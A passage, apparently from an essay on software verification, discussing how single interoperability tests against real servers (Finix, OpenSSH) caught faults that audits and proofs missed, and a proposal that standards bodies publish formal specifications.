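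The software's procedure for recovering from duplicate requests therefore could not run against the real service. One of the seven gaps was in that procedure, so the failure the audit predicted there could not happen as described. The audit had also missed the fault that did exist. More recordings from the emulator would not have revealed that fault, but one test against Finix's server did, for the same reason that OpenSSH revealed the wrong keys.

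One test was enough in both cases because the error affected every input of its kind. Random tests can miss rarer errors. A proof covers every input, but it rules out an error only if the proved property does. Cedar's termination proof ruled out the validator's endless loop, but none of the properties proved for the SSH program concerned the value of the keys.

Philipp suggests that standards bodies could publish formal specifications alongside their prose, which would provide both independence and full coverage. With such a specification for SSH, GNATprove would have rejected the wrong field order. These specifications could also contain mistakes, and a specification that was too weak would be hard to notice because programs that already work together would still pass.
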